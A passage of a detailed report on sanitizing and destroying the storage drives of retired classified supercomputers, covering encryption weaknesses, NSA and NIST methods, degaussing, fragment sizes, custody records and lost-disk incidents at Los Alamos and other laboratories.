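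The researchers also sampled the random number generators that the drives make available to the computer, and checked whether all 256 byte values appeared about equally often. Seven drives failed. A perfect generator would fail this test one time in ten, so about four of 38 good drives should fail by chance, but six of the seven had obvious faults. Two kept repeating a sequence of values from 0 to 32, and on another, one value appeared about twice as often as most others. The standard does not specify whether a drive makes its encryption keys with the same generator. If it does, an attacker might be able to guess the keys on the worst of these drives and decrypt the data left after a cryptographic erase.

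Two other findings concern the condition that a drive must encrypt everything from the start. After a change of settings, one Micron drive kept using the wrong sector size for encryption, which could leave part of an area unencrypted. Micron has fixed this in newer firmware. The researchers also excluded 12 drives that offered only password protection under a related standard, Pyrite 2, and they had repeatedly seen such drives marketed as having hardware encryption. A purchasing record that lists a drive as "self-encrypting" is therefore not enough, and staff should query the drive itself.

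Brož and colleagues tested laptop and desktop drives, several of them no longer supported, so the results may not apply to the server drives in a supercomputer. They also changed keys without running the sanitize command, and they did not open the drives to read the chips. No recent public study appears to report running sanitize commands on current server drives and then reading the flash directly. That experiment is the most relevant one for a laboratory deciding whether to trust the commands, and a weapons laboratory could do it on a few dozen of its own drives, using harmless test data.

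### NIST's reliance on IEEE 2883

Earlier editions of the NIST guideline had tables of techniques for each type of device. NIST removed these details from the 2025 edition, except for cryptographic erase, and now recommends that organizations follow IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications, or another standard they have approved.

IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out clear, purge and destroy techniques for particular storage technologies. According to Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a companion standard from January 2025, IEEE 2883.1, covers how to choose a method for a given level of risk, and another on cloud and virtual storage is in preparation. Leaving the techniques for each technology to IEEE makes sense because drive interfaces change faster than NIST revises its guideline, whose previous edition stood for almost eleven years.

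A certificate that cites only the 2025 NIST guideline does not show which command a technician sent to the drive, or whether the drive supported it. The certificate should also name the technique and the standard behind it. A site that destroys every drive by NSA's methods is also following NIST's recommendations, because NIST accepts NSA's specifications as one option.

### Why security agencies destroy working drives

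NSA does not offer a software method for erasing hard disks or flash. Its manual sets the same methods for devices holding anything from unclassified to top secret information. NSA has not published its reasons, beyond a warning that hard disks keep changing and that some methods once acceptable are no longer sufficient.

The Department of Energy was more flexible, but only within its own sites. Under the rules Orvis described in 2005, staff could clear a classified drive and reuse it in another program at the same or a higher level, with exceptions for some especially restricted programs. They could also sanitize a classified drive for unclassified work in a controlled area, but had to destroy it before it left. Livermore went further and degaussed every drive that left the site as salvage, including unclassified ones.

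In its 2008 manual, the department allowed flash memory to be purged by a chip erase followed by three overwrites, plus any further steps its security officer required. Its ban on releasing purged classified media evidently reflected concern about where the drive was going and how certain anyone could be that the data was gone, as well as about the erase method.

Scale gives that caution a good deal of support. Suppose that an erase command silently fails on a fraction *p* of drives, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of *N* drives leaves with readable data is

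1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If erasure fails on one drive in 1,000, the chance that at least one of Sierra's 4,320 local drives would leave unerased is 98.7%, and on average about four would. To bring that chance down to 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 430,000. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would require testing around 1.3 million drives without a failure. Failures would not be independent, however, because the drives in a supercomputer are often the same model with the same firmware, so either nearly all of them would erase properly or a single fault might affect thousands.

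The other difficulty is how long the erasure must hold. A buyer who suspects that a drive once held weapon data can copy the ciphertext and wait for a way to decrypt it. Chandramouli and Hibbard list how long data will stay sensitive as a factor in choosing a method, and Restricted Data has no set declassification date. A cryptographic erase in 2026 might have to protect the data for fifty years or more.

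The cipher is probably the least likely part to fail. No practical attack on AES-256 is known, and even a large quantum computer is expected to reduce its strength only to roughly that of a 128-bit key today. Ordinary mistakes are a bigger risk. Someone may find a key in an old backup, or discover years later that a drive model generated predictable keys. By then the laboratory has no way to get the drives back. If the flash had been destroyed, such a discovery would do little harm because the ciphertext would be gone too.

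### The case for reuse

The people who make this case most often sell erasure software, so their enthusiasm needs some discounting, but several of their arguments are sound.

Cost is one reason to erase drives instead of destroying them. A large machine's drives may have years of life left, and Brož and colleagues note that demand from AI is pushing up storage prices, which makes older drives worth keeping. Chandramouli and Hibbard also list environmental concerns and the difficulty of destroying some media as reasons to purge a drive instead, but they don't quantify either. The resale value of the drives is small compared with the harm of exposing a weapon design. But destroying thousands of good drives is hard to justify if the machine has only ever held published climate data.

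Advocates can also point out that the old bans date from a time when erasing a drive mostly meant overwriting it. A modern sanitize command also reaches spare flash, and a site can combine methods. If staff run a cryptographic erase and then a block erase, an attacker has to recover both the key and the ciphertext. If each method failed on one drive in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on one drive in a million. But the same firmware carries out both commands, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

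Destruction can also go wrong. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend against shredding and pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data, because modern media store data so densely and can be hard to break up. A drive that leaves a site in a locked bin also remains fully readable until it is shredded. These are good arguments against careless shredding, but they are weaker against NSA's approach, which relies on tested machines or burning. Staff can also inspect the debris, whereas they cannot inspect the inside of an erased flash drive.

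The two camps are closer on the hardest cases than they seem. Blancco, another erasure company, reports that the final NIST guideline recommends destroying media with highly sensitive data when they leave the organization. The guideline recommends purging media that stay inside, whatever their sensitivity, and allows purging for less sensitive media that leave. Both NIST and NSA would therefore call for destroying a drive from Sierra that was going to an outside buyer.

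They differ mainly on drives that stay in government hands and unclassified drives that leave. Moving a purged disk from one classified machine to another at the same level seems reasonable if the disk had no bad sectors and everyone involved has the right clearance. NSA's manual deals with disposal and recycling, so it does not obviously forbid this. Moving the disk to an unclassified system, as the Department of Energy once allowed, is not worthwhile for most sites, because it saves the price of a disk but staff then have to track that disk for the rest of its life.

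Oak Ridge's policy of accepting either cryptographic erase or destruction seems about right for unclassified machines, but the center should first ask for the manufacturer's statement on keys and error handling.

A laboratory that intends to destroy its drives can still benefit from erasing them first. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest a cryptographic erase before a drive is moved to where staff will sanitize it. On a machine the size of Sierra, operators could send the command to every working node on the last day. This would add little to the schedule, and a thief who took a drive from the storeroom would probably get only ciphertext. The drives would stay classified, and staff would guard and count them as before.

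## Destroying disks, flash and tape

Drives remain classified even after staff erase them on a machine's last day, so the laboratory has to destroy them. Hard disks and tapes store data in magnetized grains, while flash stores it as electric charge. A magnet strong enough to wipe a hard disk leaves a solid-state drive readable, so staff have to sort the drives by type before destroying any.

### The accepted methods

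In its February 2026 manual, NSA accepts any one of the methods in a row of this table:

| Medium | Degaussing | Disintegration | Burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic hard disk | Degauss, then deform the platters | In an approved machine | Above 670 °C |
| Hybrid drive (a hard disk with built-in flash) | Remove the circuit board and destroy it as a solid-state device; then treat the rest as a magnetic disk | In an approved machine, board included | Above 670 °C |
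| Heat-assisted hard disk | Not accepted | Not accepted | Above 670 °C |
| Solid-state drive or other non-volatile chip | Not accepted | In an approved machine | Above 500 °C |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss | To particles of about 2 mm | Above 650 °C |

DRAM and SRAM need only an hour without power. NSA's Evaluated Products Lists may add other methods, so staff should read the current lists alongside the manual.

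Sites can also lose a method in practice when NSA's list no longer includes a machine for it. In October 2025, NSA (2025) listed one machine that could disintegrate whole hard disks to 2 mm, the GigaBiter GB21. By April 2026, the list had no disintegrators for hard disks, although NSA (2026) still accepted the method and listed 20 current machines for deforming platters. NSA keeps discontinued models on the list as long as it approves them, so the GB21 had probably lost its approval. A site working from the April list would have to degauss and deform its hard disks, or burn them.

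Hard disks and solid-state drives can look alike, so NSA tells staff to check the manufacturer and model number when sorting them. It also warns that any enterprise hard disk made after 2012 may be a hybrid. Degaussing an intact hybrid drive erases the platters but not the flash on its circuit board.

### How a degausser erases a disk

A disk's magnetic coating consists of tiny grains, and the drive records a bit by magnetizing a group of them in one direction. Coercivity is the opposing field that brings the coating's overall magnetization to zero. At that strength only about half the magnetization has reversed, so a degausser needs a much stronger field to reverse every grain. Engineers measure coercivity in oersteds (Oe) and a degausser's field in gauss. The two units are numerically equal in air, so the figures are directly comparable.

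NSA (2025) lists approved degaussers and gives a rating for each type of medium. The last row of this table comes from a Seagate patent, *Method and apparatus for degaussing heat-assisted magnetic recording media*.

| Medium | Coercivity (Oe) |
|---|---|
| Hard disks made in 1995 or earlier | 2,200 |
| Hard disks, 1996–2000 | 3,000 |
| Hard disks, 2001 | 3,800 |
| Hard disks, 2002–2003 | 4,200 |
| Hard disks, 2004–2022 | 5,000 |
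| IBM 3592 and StorageTek T10000 tape | 2,500 |
| LTO-4 and LTO-5 tape | 2,800 |
| LTO-6, LTO-7 and LTO-8 tape | 3,000 |
| Heat-assisted hard disks | 10,000–100,000 |

NSA also gives separate ratings for longitudinal and perpendicular recording. In older disks the magnetization lies flat along the track, and in newer ones it points into or out of the surface. NSA rates disks made in 2006 and 2007 for both types, and later disks only for perpendicular recording.

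A degausser's rating is the highest coercivity it can erase, which is much lower than the field it produces. The Garner TS-1XT-e, for example, belongs to a series that NSA rates for 5,000 Oe disks. According to Data Destroyers' *TS-1XT-e Degausser*, a reseller's page, it sends a pulse of 20,000 gauss through the drive, four times the disk's coercivity. All 14 models in current production on the October 2025 list have the same ratings, 5,000 Oe for disks and 3,000 Oe for tape. Two discontinued models are rated for tape only up to 2,800 Oe, so using one on LTO-6 cartridges would exceed its rating.

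NSA no longer accepts new degaussers for evaluation if their field is below 30,000 gauss, because disk technology has advanced. Garner has a stronger model, the TS-4XT, which produces at least 30,000 gauss and peaks above 40,000, according to Machine Solution's *Garner TS 4XT Degausser 30000 Gauss Class*. That page describes the model's NSA testing as pending, and the model was not on the October 2025 list.

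NSA's coercivity table stops at disks made in 2022 and omits LTO-9 tape, which went on sale in 2021. A laboratory retiring newer media should ask NSA's sanitization research center for a rating before relying on a degausser. If it can't get one, burning is the safer choice.

Degaussing also wipes the servo tracks, the magnetic marks that a drive's heads use to find their position. The drive can no longer read its own platters, so staff can't use it to check whether the data is gone. A drive that went through a weak degausser may look exactly like one that was degaussed properly.

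Permanent-magnet degaussers lose strength for good after a hard knock or above 48.9 °C, and models that produce an electric pulse gradually weaken with use, so NSA requires a test before each session. Its degausser list includes three approved field-checking devices, all from one manufacturer. If a test fails, staff have to contact the degausser's manufacturer and must not service the machine themselves. They would also be wise to treat every drive processed since the last good test as undegaussed, which is much easier if the drives are still on site.

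After degaussing a hard disk, staff still have to deform its platters. A listed deformer bends, punches or waffles them within 30 seconds. Deforming alone doesn't sanitize a disk, because a bent platter still has its magnetic pattern.

### Heat-assisted drives

Disk makers increase capacity by shrinking the grains, but very small grains of ordinary material lose their magnetization too easily. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) uses an iron-platinum alloy whose grains hold their magnetization much more firmly. According to slides by the disk maker HGST (2014), the alloy's magnetic anisotropy, which is how strongly its magnetization resists changing direction, is about ten times that of the ordinary material.

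The write head can't reverse the magnetization of the alloy's grains at room temperature. A laser therefore heats a small spot above the Curie temperature, at which the alloy loses its magnetization, and the head's field sets the new direction as the spot cools. Once cool, the coating is very stable again, so it retains data well but is hard to degauss.

Wang, Ju and Gage (2019), in *Method and apparatus for degaussing heat-assisted magnetic recording media*, the Seagate patent, describe three ways to erase these disks:

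- A superconducting magnet could apply more than 50,000 Oe at room temperature, which would take about 1 to 10 seconds.
- An oven or laser could heat the disk to about 400–500 °C. The magnetization becomes random as the disk cools, even without a magnet.
- A conventional magnet of 10,000–20,000 Oe could work on a disk heated to about 200 °C.

Wang and colleagues give 40,000–60,000 Oe as an example of room-temperature coercivity. A 20,000-gauss degausser would be too weak for a disk with that coercivity, and even a 30,000-gauss one would probably leave data behind. The patent describes designs for erasing equipment, but the NSA's April 2026 list accepts only burning for these drives.

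The minimum of 670 °C is well above the temperature at which the magnetization becomes random. It is also just above the melting point of aluminum, 660 °C, which may be why NSA chose it for hard disks. HGST's slides show heat-assisted disks with platters of heat-resistant glass, so a platter might stay intact in the furnace. Its data would still be gone if the whole platter reached the required temperature.

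Staff can recognize these drives by their labels. NSA says that any hard disk made after 2020 may be heat-assisted, and that heat-assisted drives sold in the United States must have a statement of compliance with federal laser standards. The statement cites Laser Notice No. 56, dated 21 February 2023, but NSA has also published a version dated 8 May 2019, so it makes sense to look for the notice number and ignore the date. Drives sold in the European Union have the words "Class 1 consumer laser product EN 50689:2021".

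Staff who strip every label along with the classification markings may lose the easiest way to identify heat-assisted drives. They should sort the drives or record their model numbers first.

In October 2025, NSA required burning for drives that use microwaves to help write data (MAMR), but its April 2026 list mentions only heat-assisted drives. The list gives no reason for the change, so a site with microwave-assisted drives should ask NSA before degaussing them.

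To dispose of a file system with 30,000 heat-assisted disks, a laboratory would have to burn more than 15 tonnes of drives, under guard, in a furnace that reaches NSA's minimum temperature. The laboratory should find such a furnace, or choose a different kind of drive, before signing the purchase contract.

### How much data fits on a fragment

NSA's limit for disintegrated hard disks is 2 mm on the longest edge. A platter that stores 1 terabit per square inch, a reasonable figure for a recent disk, can hold a surprising amount in that space. A square inch is 645 square millimeters, so a square piece with 2 mm sides has

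1,000 gigabits × 4 / 645 ≈ 6.2 gigabits ≈ 0.78 GB

on each surface, or about 1.6 GB if the platter has data on both sides.

Flash is denser. With 20 gigabits per square millimeter as a round figure for recent chips, the same piece would hold

20 gigabits × 4 = 80 gigabits = 10 GB

Manufacturers also stack several silicon chips, or dies, in one package. A 2 mm particle containing a full stack of eight dies could hold 80 GB, although grinding would probably separate some of the layers.

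| Side of a square piece | Disk platter, per surface | Flash, per die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm (1/250 inch) | 2 MB | 26 MB |
| 2 mm | 0.78 GB | 10 GB |
| 1 cm | 19 GB | A whole die, about 125 GB |
| 1 inch | 125 GB | A whole die, about 125 GB |

A fragment of platter holds many short extracts of data rather than one continuous stretch of a file. On a disk with 2 million bits per inch along each track and 500,000 tracks per inch (1 terabit per square inch), about 39,000 tracks would cross a 2 mm piece, each with roughly 20 kB on it. Between the 20 kB on one track and the 20 kB on the next, nearly 2 MB would be on other fragments. An attacker would get tens of thousands of extracts, each long enough to hold a page or two of an input file.

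*The Smell of Molten Projects in the Morning* (2009), a blog post, quotes an unnamed text that recommends much smaller particles. Its maximum is 1/250 inch, small enough that no piece could hold a complete 512-byte sector, which the text treats as the smallest recoverable block.

A particle of that size can now hold a whole 512-byte sector, because 0.1 mm of track holds about 1,000 bytes. Many modern disks, however, use 4,096-byte sectors, and a particle under about 0.4 mm is too short to hold one. NSA's 2 mm limit is five times that length, so a fragment can still hold plenty of data, and NSA must be relying on the difficulty of reading it.

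### Whether anyone could read it

An attacker would first need an image of the magnetic pattern, which a magnetic force microscope can make by moving a tiny magnetic tip over the surface. Oxford Instruments' *Degaussing Hard Drive* (2020) shows such a microscope imaging a perpendicular disk degaussed with a field of about 0.5 tesla (5,000 gauss). At the density above, though, each bit is about 13 nm long and 51 nm wide, close to the limit of what these microscopes can resolve.

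Imaging is also slow. One side of a 2 mm square fragment contains 40,000 areas of 10 by 10 micrometers. At ten minutes per area, which would be quick for such fine detail, one microscope would need about nine months to image them all. A well-funded agency could use many microscopes, but it would have to know which of several million fragments were worth imaging.

An attacker would then have to turn the image into data. Recycling Today points out that each manufacturer chooses its own way of arranging and encoding data on a platter, whereas CDs and DVDs follow published standards. This makes a piece of an optical disc easier to interpret. An intelligence service could study intact drives of the same model, so the secrecy of the encoding would slow it down but might not stop it.

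*Data Reconstruction from a Hard Disk Drive using Magnetic Force Microscopy*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, describes processing microscope images of a modern disk and passing them through a simulation of the drive's decoding circuits to estimate the recorded bits. The test used a specially prepared drive, which is a much easier target than a scrap from an unknown drive.

Shredding adds damage that such a test leaves out. In *Magnetic media destruction question*, a January 2026 post to a cryptography mailing list, Peter doubted that anyone could get a signal from a bent, rough-edged fragment if the recording can only be read by a head flying a few nanometers above a moving platter. He said he was unsure whether an attacker would need to rebuild the platter.

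Researchers from NIST and a federal telecommunications laboratory used magnetic sensors to recover audio from a piece of tape supplied by crash investigators. This shows that fragments of older media can be read, but sound on tape takes up far more space than a bit on a modern disk.

No one seems to have publicly reported recovering useful data from a 2 mm piece of a modern platter or flash die. Cutting a flash die severs the wiring that the controller uses to read it, so an attacker would have to measure tiny charges in cells stacked hundreds of layers deep. The lack of public cases is only moderately reassuring for weapon data, which may still be sensitive when better microscopes become available.

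For magnetic disks, a laboratory can avoid most of this uncertainty by degaussing first. Fragments of a properly degaussed platter hold no readable data, whatever their size, so degaussing followed by coarse shredding is arguably safer than fine disintegration alone, if the degausser works. Flash has no equivalent to degaussing, so its safety depends on particle size or furnace temperature. NSA's 500 °C is far too cool to melt silicon, and presumably works by driving out the stored charge and ruining the chip.

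### Shredding on site or sending drives away

A June 2026 Defense Department checklist requires military sites to have either destruction equipment or a disposal plan that protects the media in transit. A site with neither fails the check, according to STIG Viewer's web copy of the item, *V 245838* (2026). The requirement does not clearly apply to Department of Energy laboratories, but they face the same choice.

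Owning the equipment gives the best custody. Drives can go from the locked store to the degausser without leaving a guarded building, and staff can stop if a machine fails its test. The disadvantages are the purchase price and the chance that the equipment will sit idle for years between large retirements, although regular batches of failed drives would give it some use.

A degausser need not slow the work down much. Data Destroyers says its TS-1XT-e degausser can process 150 drives an hour, or 1,200 in an eight-hour day. The mobile shredder that Oak Ridge National Laboratory hired for Alpine could take up to 3,500 drives a day, but the job averaged about 1,060 a day over some 40 working days, so one degausser could have kept up.

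Adding a degausser would also bring Oak Ridge's method close to NSA's for classified disks. The contractor's shredder leaves strips a few inches long, which would be far too large without degaussing, but NSA approves any hard drive shredder for deforming platters that have already been degaussed. A laboratory with ordinary magnetic disks could therefore degauss them with its own approved machine, hire a mobile shredder, and recycle the metal once the remains are declassified. Oak Ridge keeps the money from recycled metal in its own budget, which recovers a little of the cost.

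This arrangement would not work for flash. Securis' *Classified Data*, a contractor's sales page, says that solid-state drives and memory cards literally "fall through the cracks" of most destruction equipment. The company offers to grind them to 2 mm particles and to destroy classified drives at the customer's site or its own.

Hiring a contractor may be cheaper than buying a shredder for a site that needs one only once every few years, though the need for escorts and cleared operators would reduce the saving. A contractor's degausser needs close scrutiny, because knocks and heat in the truck may weaken a permanent-magnet model. The laboratory's staff should watch the test of its magnetic field themselves.

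Some government bodies can instead have classified equipment destroyed at NSA's central facility at Fort Meade, Maryland. NSA's *Classified Materiel Conversion (CMC)* limits the service to NSA, other intelligence agencies, certain military units, and a few other agencies and contractors. A contractor generally needs a current contract with NSA or another intelligence agency. Weapons laboratories do some intelligence work, so parts of them may qualify, but a computer used for stockpile simulations probably would not.

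Those who do qualify have to do a lot of preparation. NSA's *Information & Required Disposition Procedures Manual for CMC Account Holders* (2022) sets these rules:

- Staff must take hard disks apart and send the bare platters, without frames, covers or screws.
- They can send solid-state drives whole, after removing any battery.
- They must remove outer metal parts from tapes, which the facility burns.
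- No box may weigh more than 40 pounds.
- Material up to Secret can go by a secure courier, but most material above Secret has to go through the Defense Courier service.

Taking hard disks apart would take up most of the schedule for a large file system. NSA provides an illustrated guide to disassembly and may reject badly prepared drives. At ten minutes per drive, Alpine's 32,494 disks would take one person about 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half working years. Solid-state drives would be much less trouble. If Sierra's 4,320 local drives weighed half a pound each, they would fit into 54 boxes.

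The more serious drawback is that customers other than NSA have to send platters with their magnetic pattern intact, and are responsible for them until they reach the facility. NSA refuses crushed drives, and accepts degaussed ones only if they held its own data. Erasing the drives before taking them apart would reduce the harm if a box went missing.

In return, the customer gets a signed receipt and does not have to buy or test any destruction equipment. NSA's instructions mention no fee for accepted items, only postage and the cost of processing anything sent without authorization. The service makes sense for an intelligence office with a few boxes of drives a year, but destroying a supercomputer's disks on site is safer and less work than sending them to NSA.

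### Sandia's stacked methods

Some laboratories use several methods on the same drive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Media Sanitization* (2012), a set of slides about used electronics at its New Mexico site, gives this sequence for hard disks:

1. Staff remove the drive from the computer.
2. They overwrite it seven times.
3. They dismantle it, recycle the scrap metal and recover the neodymium magnets.
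4. They degauss the aluminum platters.
5. They shred the platters and recycle them.

The slides do not describe these drives as classified. Sandia called its approach "highly conservative" and treated everything as if it might be national security information. Other unclassified media, such as tapes and flash, went to an incinerator with a witness present. In April 2012 the laboratory gave 1,358 computers without hard drives to schools and school districts.

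Overwriting comes first because a degaussed drive can't be overwritten. Each step covers a different kind of failure. Overwriting protects the data if a drive goes missing before it is degaussed, degaussing erases bad sectors that the overwrite missed, and shredding protects data on a platter that someone forgot to degauss, though only partially if the pieces are large. A fault in the drive's firmware would not affect degaussing or shredding.

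Seven overwrites are hard to justify, and the slides include the question of whether this was "over-kill". At 200 MB per second, seven passes over an 8 TB disk would take more than three days. Overwriting also could not have replaced the later steps on a classified drive, because Defense Department guidance reproduced on STIG Viewer does not allow a drive to be declassified that way.

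## Proving that every drive was destroyed

To prove that it destroyed every drive, a laboratory needs a complete list of its drives and a destruction record to match each one. The debris is not enough, because it looks the same if someone has taken one drive out of thousands. Using several methods on each drive, as Sandia did, does not account for drives that never reached the machines.

### The record for each drive

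In its 2008 manual, the Department of Energy required anyone who purged a classified drive to label it and to document:

- its serial number, make and model
- the most restrictive information it had held
- the reason for purging it
- the procedure
- the date, with the person's printed name and signature

A destruction record needs the same details, plus a witness's signature. It should also identify the machine used and the date of its last test, so that staff can trace the affected drives if a degausser later fails. Staff have to keep all of this in a separate log, because the label is shredded with the drive unless they remove it first, as NSA instructs.

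In its 2007 guidance, the Department of Energy also wanted the label on a purged drive to state that the drive contained no classified information. The 2008 list leaves this out. That was probably wise, since people would stop guarding a drive labeled this way even if the purge had failed.

A record made only at the shredder leaves out the weeks or months since the drive left the rack, so the log should record each time the drive changes hands. The Department of Energy's *Classified Matter Protection and Control* (2017), which sets procedures for the department's headquarters, requires this kind of history for its most sensitive items, including where each came from, who is personally responsible for it, and what finally happened to it.

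### When the rules require a witness

The headquarters procedures require an office to track some classified items, called accountable items, individually. Destroying an accountable item requires two people with the right clearances, one to do the work and one to watch, and they must complete a destruction form. One cleared person may destroy any other classified item without a witness or a record.

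Most classified items are in the second group. Until 12 April 2011, removable media with Secret Restricted Data were accountable. Since then, they have been accountable only under a narrower definition that covers all Top Secret material, Secret Restricted Data stored outside an approved security area, and a few special categories such as Sigma 14, a tightly restricted class of weapon data. About five weeks after this change, the department cancelled its 2008 manual, including its requirement to track retired media.

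Under the headquarters rules, one person could shred a drive of Secret-level weapon simulations without recording the destruction. A weapons laboratory may well require more, so anyone assessing a supercomputer's retirement should check whether the site's security plan treats every drive as accountable.

A witness should watch every drive being destroyed, because the extra work is modest. A degausser that handles 150 drives an hour would need about 233 hours for the 34,880 disks in the earlier example of a large file system, or roughly six weeks of a witness's time. The witness should work for the laboratory, even if a contractor runs the machine. At the department's central destruction facility in Maryland, the operator will not sign the form as either the destroyer or the witness, and the office that owns the item has to send both people.

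Headquarters offices keep destruction certificates for five years for Top Secret items and two years for Secret and Confidential ones. These periods are too short for weapon data, because if a drive turns up for sale ten years later, the laboratory will want to know whether its records list the drive as destroyed. Keeping a spreadsheet with 34,880 rows for longer would cost almost nothing.

### Matching the lists

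Once the last batch is finished, staff compare the destruction log with the list of every drive that ever entered the machine:

original drives + replacements + used spares = destroyed + still in storage + sent elsewhere with approval

For Sierra's compute nodes, the left side would be 4,320 original drives plus about 390 replacements over six years, or about 4,710, not counting any used spares.

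If one Sierra drive is missing and someone has shredded a drive from another machine by mistake, the totals will still match. Staff therefore need to compare serial numbers in both directions, looking for drives that arrived but have no destruction record and for destroyed drives that were never on the list.

More drives than expected may belong in the category "sent elsewhere". Slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe burying classified hard drives instead of destroying them, under approval memos from the department and the Nevada National Security Site. A buried drive needs its own entry, with its location, so that nobody later counts it as shredded.

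The serial numbers on a certificate of destruction may not match the owner's records. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the brokerage arm of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, describes one example. In 2017 a contractor removed 61 servers from one of the firm's New Jersey sites and supplied a certificate of destruction for them. The firm's rules required a certificate listing each of the 244 hard drives inside. The contractor sent a new certificate, but none of its serial numbers could readily be matched to the firm's records.

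Each drive had more than one serial number, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives were already scrap, so nobody could check them again. With help from the server and drive manufacturers, the firm eventually confirmed that the drives were its own.

A laboratory can avoid mismatched records by choosing in advance which number will identify each drive, preferably the one the drive reports electronically if it is also printed on the label. Staff should scan the barcode, since people make mistakes when they copy long numbers by hand. Most importantly, they should compare the lists of drives while the drives still exist. They can scan a batch into a locked bin, resolve any mismatches, and scan each drive again as it goes into the destruction machine.

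### What a sample can show

Checking every purged drive takes a long time, so the Department of Energy allowed its sites to check a random sample. In 2007 it asked for at least 20% of purged media, and its 2008 manual asked for at least 5%. Both times, the checkers had to be people who had not done the purging. The 2008 manual also required them to have clearances for anything they might see if the purge had failed.

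The department did not explain the lower figure, but the workload is a likely reason. Reading a 3 TB disk takes five and a half hours, so a 20% sample of 10,000 disks requires about 11,000 hours of reading and a 5% sample about 2,800. A site can shorten the elapsed time by reading several disks at once.

The smaller sample is much more likely to miss a fault. If staff check a fraction *s* of a large batch and *k* drives in it were not purged, the chance that the sample includes none of those *k* drives is about

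(1 − *s*)^*k*

With ten unpurged drives, this is 0.95^10, or 60%, for a 5% sample, and 0.8^10, or 11%, for a 20% sample.

| Unpurged drives in the batch | Chance that a 5% sample misses all of them | 20% sample | 50% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A 5% sample is a reasonable way to detect a faulty procedure that affects dozens of drives, but it would probably miss a single drive that a technician skipped.

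These figures assume that the check always detects a failed purge, but reading back a flash drive can miss one. If the check catches only half of the failures, a 20% sample misses all ten bad drives 35% of the time instead of 11%.

Sampling also can't find a missing drive, because checkers choose only from the drives in front of them. So destruction needs a full count, which is much quicker than reading the drives. At ten seconds per scan, one person could record 4,320 drives in 12 hours.

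An outside auditor can still test the records with a sample, by picking serial numbers at random from the delivery and replacement lists and asking for each drive's destruction record. This works better than starting from the destruction records, because missing drives aren't in them. But if ten of Sierra's 4,710 drives had disappeared, tracing 5% of the list would again miss all ten about 60% of the time, so the laboratory itself has to check every serial number against the destruction records.

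### Missing and imaginary disks at Los Alamos

Los Alamos has had trouble with missing drives and with records of disks that never existed. In May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, staff discovered that two hard drives with nuclear weapon data were missing from a vault. The drives were part of an emergency response team's kit. They turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area that had already been searched. People with access to the vault could take the drives without signing for them, so the laboratory had no record of who had them last.

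In December 2003 the laboratory could not account for ten more disks and stopped some work while it retrained employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the laboratory then moved data to secure networks and destroyed old media, reducing its holdings from more than 80,000 items to about 35,000. In March 2004 it emerged that someone had destroyed a classified disk without the proper paperwork. Such a disk is hard to tell from a stolen one, because in both cases the inventory lists a disk that the laboratory cannot find.

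On 7 July 2004, staff reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student, and on 16 July the director suspended almost all work at the laboratory. Thousands of employees joined the search for the disks.

The inventory at Los Alamos National Laboratory listed bar codes for disks that nobody had ever created, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). An FBI investigation reached the same conclusion. The laboratory could have found the mistake within days, but two employees signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory, as its director explained in SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The laboratory fired them both.

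Some operations did not fully resume until May 2005. Los Alamos estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO found neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not tracked the time people spent on the shutdown. The laser accident and a series of other safety incidents had also led to the shutdown, along with the disks.

Spending at other sites is a clearer measure of what the two disks that never existed cost. On 23 July the Department of Energy told all its sites to stop using their most sensitive removable media until they had counted them. Sites other than Los Alamos reported spending $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. Space War reported that NNSA also cut the University of California's fee for running Los Alamos by $5.8 million.

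The same error could easily occur with a supercomputer. If staff build the inventory from a purchase order or a packing list, it may include drives that never arrived and that will appear to be missing years later. Staff should add a drive to the inventory only when they have it in their hands, and someone other than the drives' custodian should do the periodic counts.

### What inspectors found at other sites

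Los Alamos also sold a surplus computer at auction in 2005 with its hard drive still inside, according to *Audit says Los Alamos Lab broke rules* (2006). The drive came from a training facility and held unclassified documents on budgets, attendance and procedures for sending classified information, Information Security News reported. Workers had failed to remove the drive, and a second person could have caught the mistake by checking the drive bay before the sale.

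The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Destruction of Classified Hard Drives at Sandia National Laboratory-New Mexico* (2006) covers a more serious case. Route Fifty's *Energy, NNSA disagree over security practices* (2006) reports that Sandia degaussed classified drives but did not then destroy them, although department policy required it to. Employees kept no audit trail for classified removable media, used an off-site destruction facility without the department's approval, and did not make sure that drives were destroyed on the day they left the laboratory.

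If the degausser worked properly, it erased the data on those drives. But without an audit trail, Sandia would have struggled to show that every drive had been degaussed.

At Idaho National Laboratory, auditors found a box of old hard drives that had been outdoors for at least two years. Some had been degaussed and others had not, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors rap DOE's computer disposal methods* (2007). Officials thought some of the untreated drives might hold sensitive unclassified information, and visitors could walk around the storage area unsupervised. Since a degaussed drive looks like any other, the laboratory would have needed labels or a list of serial numbers to tell them apart. Without either, the only safe course is to degauss every drive in the box.

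A month later, Nextgov's *Lab not wiping sensitive data before discarding machines, DOE finds* (2007) described similar gaps at a department laboratory. Officials had not checked computers for embedded memory, tested the drives they reused, or kept adequate records of the devices they wiped. Inspector General Gregory Friedman complained that NNSA and other major parts of the department had been slow to apply its policy despite years of similar findings.

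### The FBI's uncounted drives

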